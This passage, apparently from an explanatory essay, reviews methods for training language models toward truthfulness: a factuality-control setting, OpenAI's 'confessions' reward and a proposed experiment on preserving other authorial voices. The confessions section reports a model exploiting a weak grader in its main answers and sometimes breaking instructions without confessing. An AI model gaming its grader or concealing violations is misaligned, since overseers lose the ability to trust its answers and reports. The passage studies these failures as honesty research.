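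To make training examples, Gong and colleagues first had Mistral write an ordinary biography. GPT-4 split it into claims, and Mistral estimated the probability that each was true. They then removed the least certain claims until the share supported by Wikipedia reached the target, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a text. For example, a biography might have ten claims, three of them false, with the false ones ranked first, second and fifth when the claims are ordered from least to most certain. Removing the first two leaves seven true claims out of eight, which meets an 80 percent target. Reaching 100 percent requires removing the first five, two of which are true. They repeated this for targets from 10 to 100 percent, which gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people.

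The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the target.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction without training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The untrained model ignored the accuracy target, while the trained one wrote more accurately as the target rose. But three quarters of the biographies written to a 100 percent target still contained at least one error. The setting is also badly calibrated. A user who wants 90 percent accuracy does better to ask for 100, because a fully correct text also meets the 90 percent target.

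The setting works like the control codes in CTRL, with one code for each level of caution. The training examples differ only in what the procedure removed, so the setting does not select a more knowledgeable author. Gong and colleagues changed all the model's weights but tested it only on biographies, so they did not measure whether it could still write fiction or had kept its other skills. Their measure of informativeness counts false claims as well as true ones.

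### A separate reward for an honest report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write its main answer under the usual mixture of rewards, then a "confession" that is rewarded only for honesty. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

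In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes as the chef and puts a word count after each sentence, though some of the counts are wrong. It then admits in a separate confession that it did not follow the pattern, so it can be honest without breaking character in the letter.

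OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That figure depends partly on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22 percent of those violations.

The separation also held when OpenAI used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

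Most missed confessions came from confusion, including cases where the model did not detect its own mistake. This limits the method's use against hallucination, because a model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia will not report that answer as an error. Confessions also leave the faults in the main answer, so they can make a system more honest overall without making its answers more accurate. The same weights produce the confession and the main answer, so training the confession could still change how the model writes stories.

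### How close these methods come to one truthful author among many

Demski wants a truthful author that users can select explicitly, that leaves every other author unchanged and that can imitate the others on request. HARPO produces a single model that is more faithful in everything it writes, with no separate truthful author. Replay, averaging and training on the model's own samples reduce the damage to the other authors, but they don't create a separate truthful author either.

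The factuality setting lets users select an author that differs from the others in caution rather than knowledge. Confessions train an honest author with its own reward. It can write after any other author, but it reports on the answer instead of replacing it. The switchable module comes closest to training for truth while keeping other abilities, because the other authors are unchanged whenever it is off. So far, though, its honest persona only reviews what the original model has written.

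A closer approximation would train a module to answer questions itself. The binary factuality reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used could teach it to avoid errors and say "I don't know", and extra exercises could teach it to imitate other authors on request. None of these studies combined the parts in this way.

### An experiment on the other authors

To test whether a model can still write as other authors after training for truth, researchers could train several versions of one open model with the same factuality reward. One version would have no protection against losing this ability. Others would add replay, a KL penalty on stories and imitations, averaging with the original weights, or a switchable module. Researchers would also train a version on mathematics for the same length of time, to show how much of any loss comes from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training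 for truth.

The first test would use real texts published after the model's pretraining ended, half by reliable writers and half by unreliable ones, such as astrologers, quack doctors and conspiracy theorists. Researchers would give each model the beginning of a text, measure its average penalty per token on the rest, and compare that with the original model's penalty. A rise of 0.2 means the writer's actual words have become about 18 percent less probable.

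| Change for reliable writers | Change for unreliable writers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the model predicts both as well as before |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | general drift |
| 0 | +0.2 | truth training has changed what mistaken authors would write |

A model may still predict an astrologer's writing but refuse to imitate it, so the second test would ask for imitations directly. Judges who do not know which model wrote a text would try to match it to the author it imitates. Researchers would also question the model, in character, on subjects where the real author is known to have been wrong. For example, a model imitating a physician from 1800 should blame malaria on bad air. It would fail if it named the parasite or made an error that no physician of the time would have made.

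To measure variety, researchers would have each model answer a set of open requests 100 times and count how many answers differ in substance. NoveltyBench and SimBench could supplement this count. Researchers would also need to run ordinary tests of arithmetic, programming and copy-editing, including requests to correct the grammar of a false sentence.

Researchers should compare versions that make equally few factual errors, because a model that has barely changed will still be able to write in other voices. They would need several training runs for each method and a fact-checker that wasn't used to provide the reward. The system would pass every test of fiction if someone switched the module off by hand, so it should have to choose the mode itself. In one test conversation, the user could request a swindler's sales pitch for a medicine, then step out of the fiction and ask whether the medicine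 works. The system fails if the swindler corrects himself during the pitch or if the answer to the second question repeats his claims.
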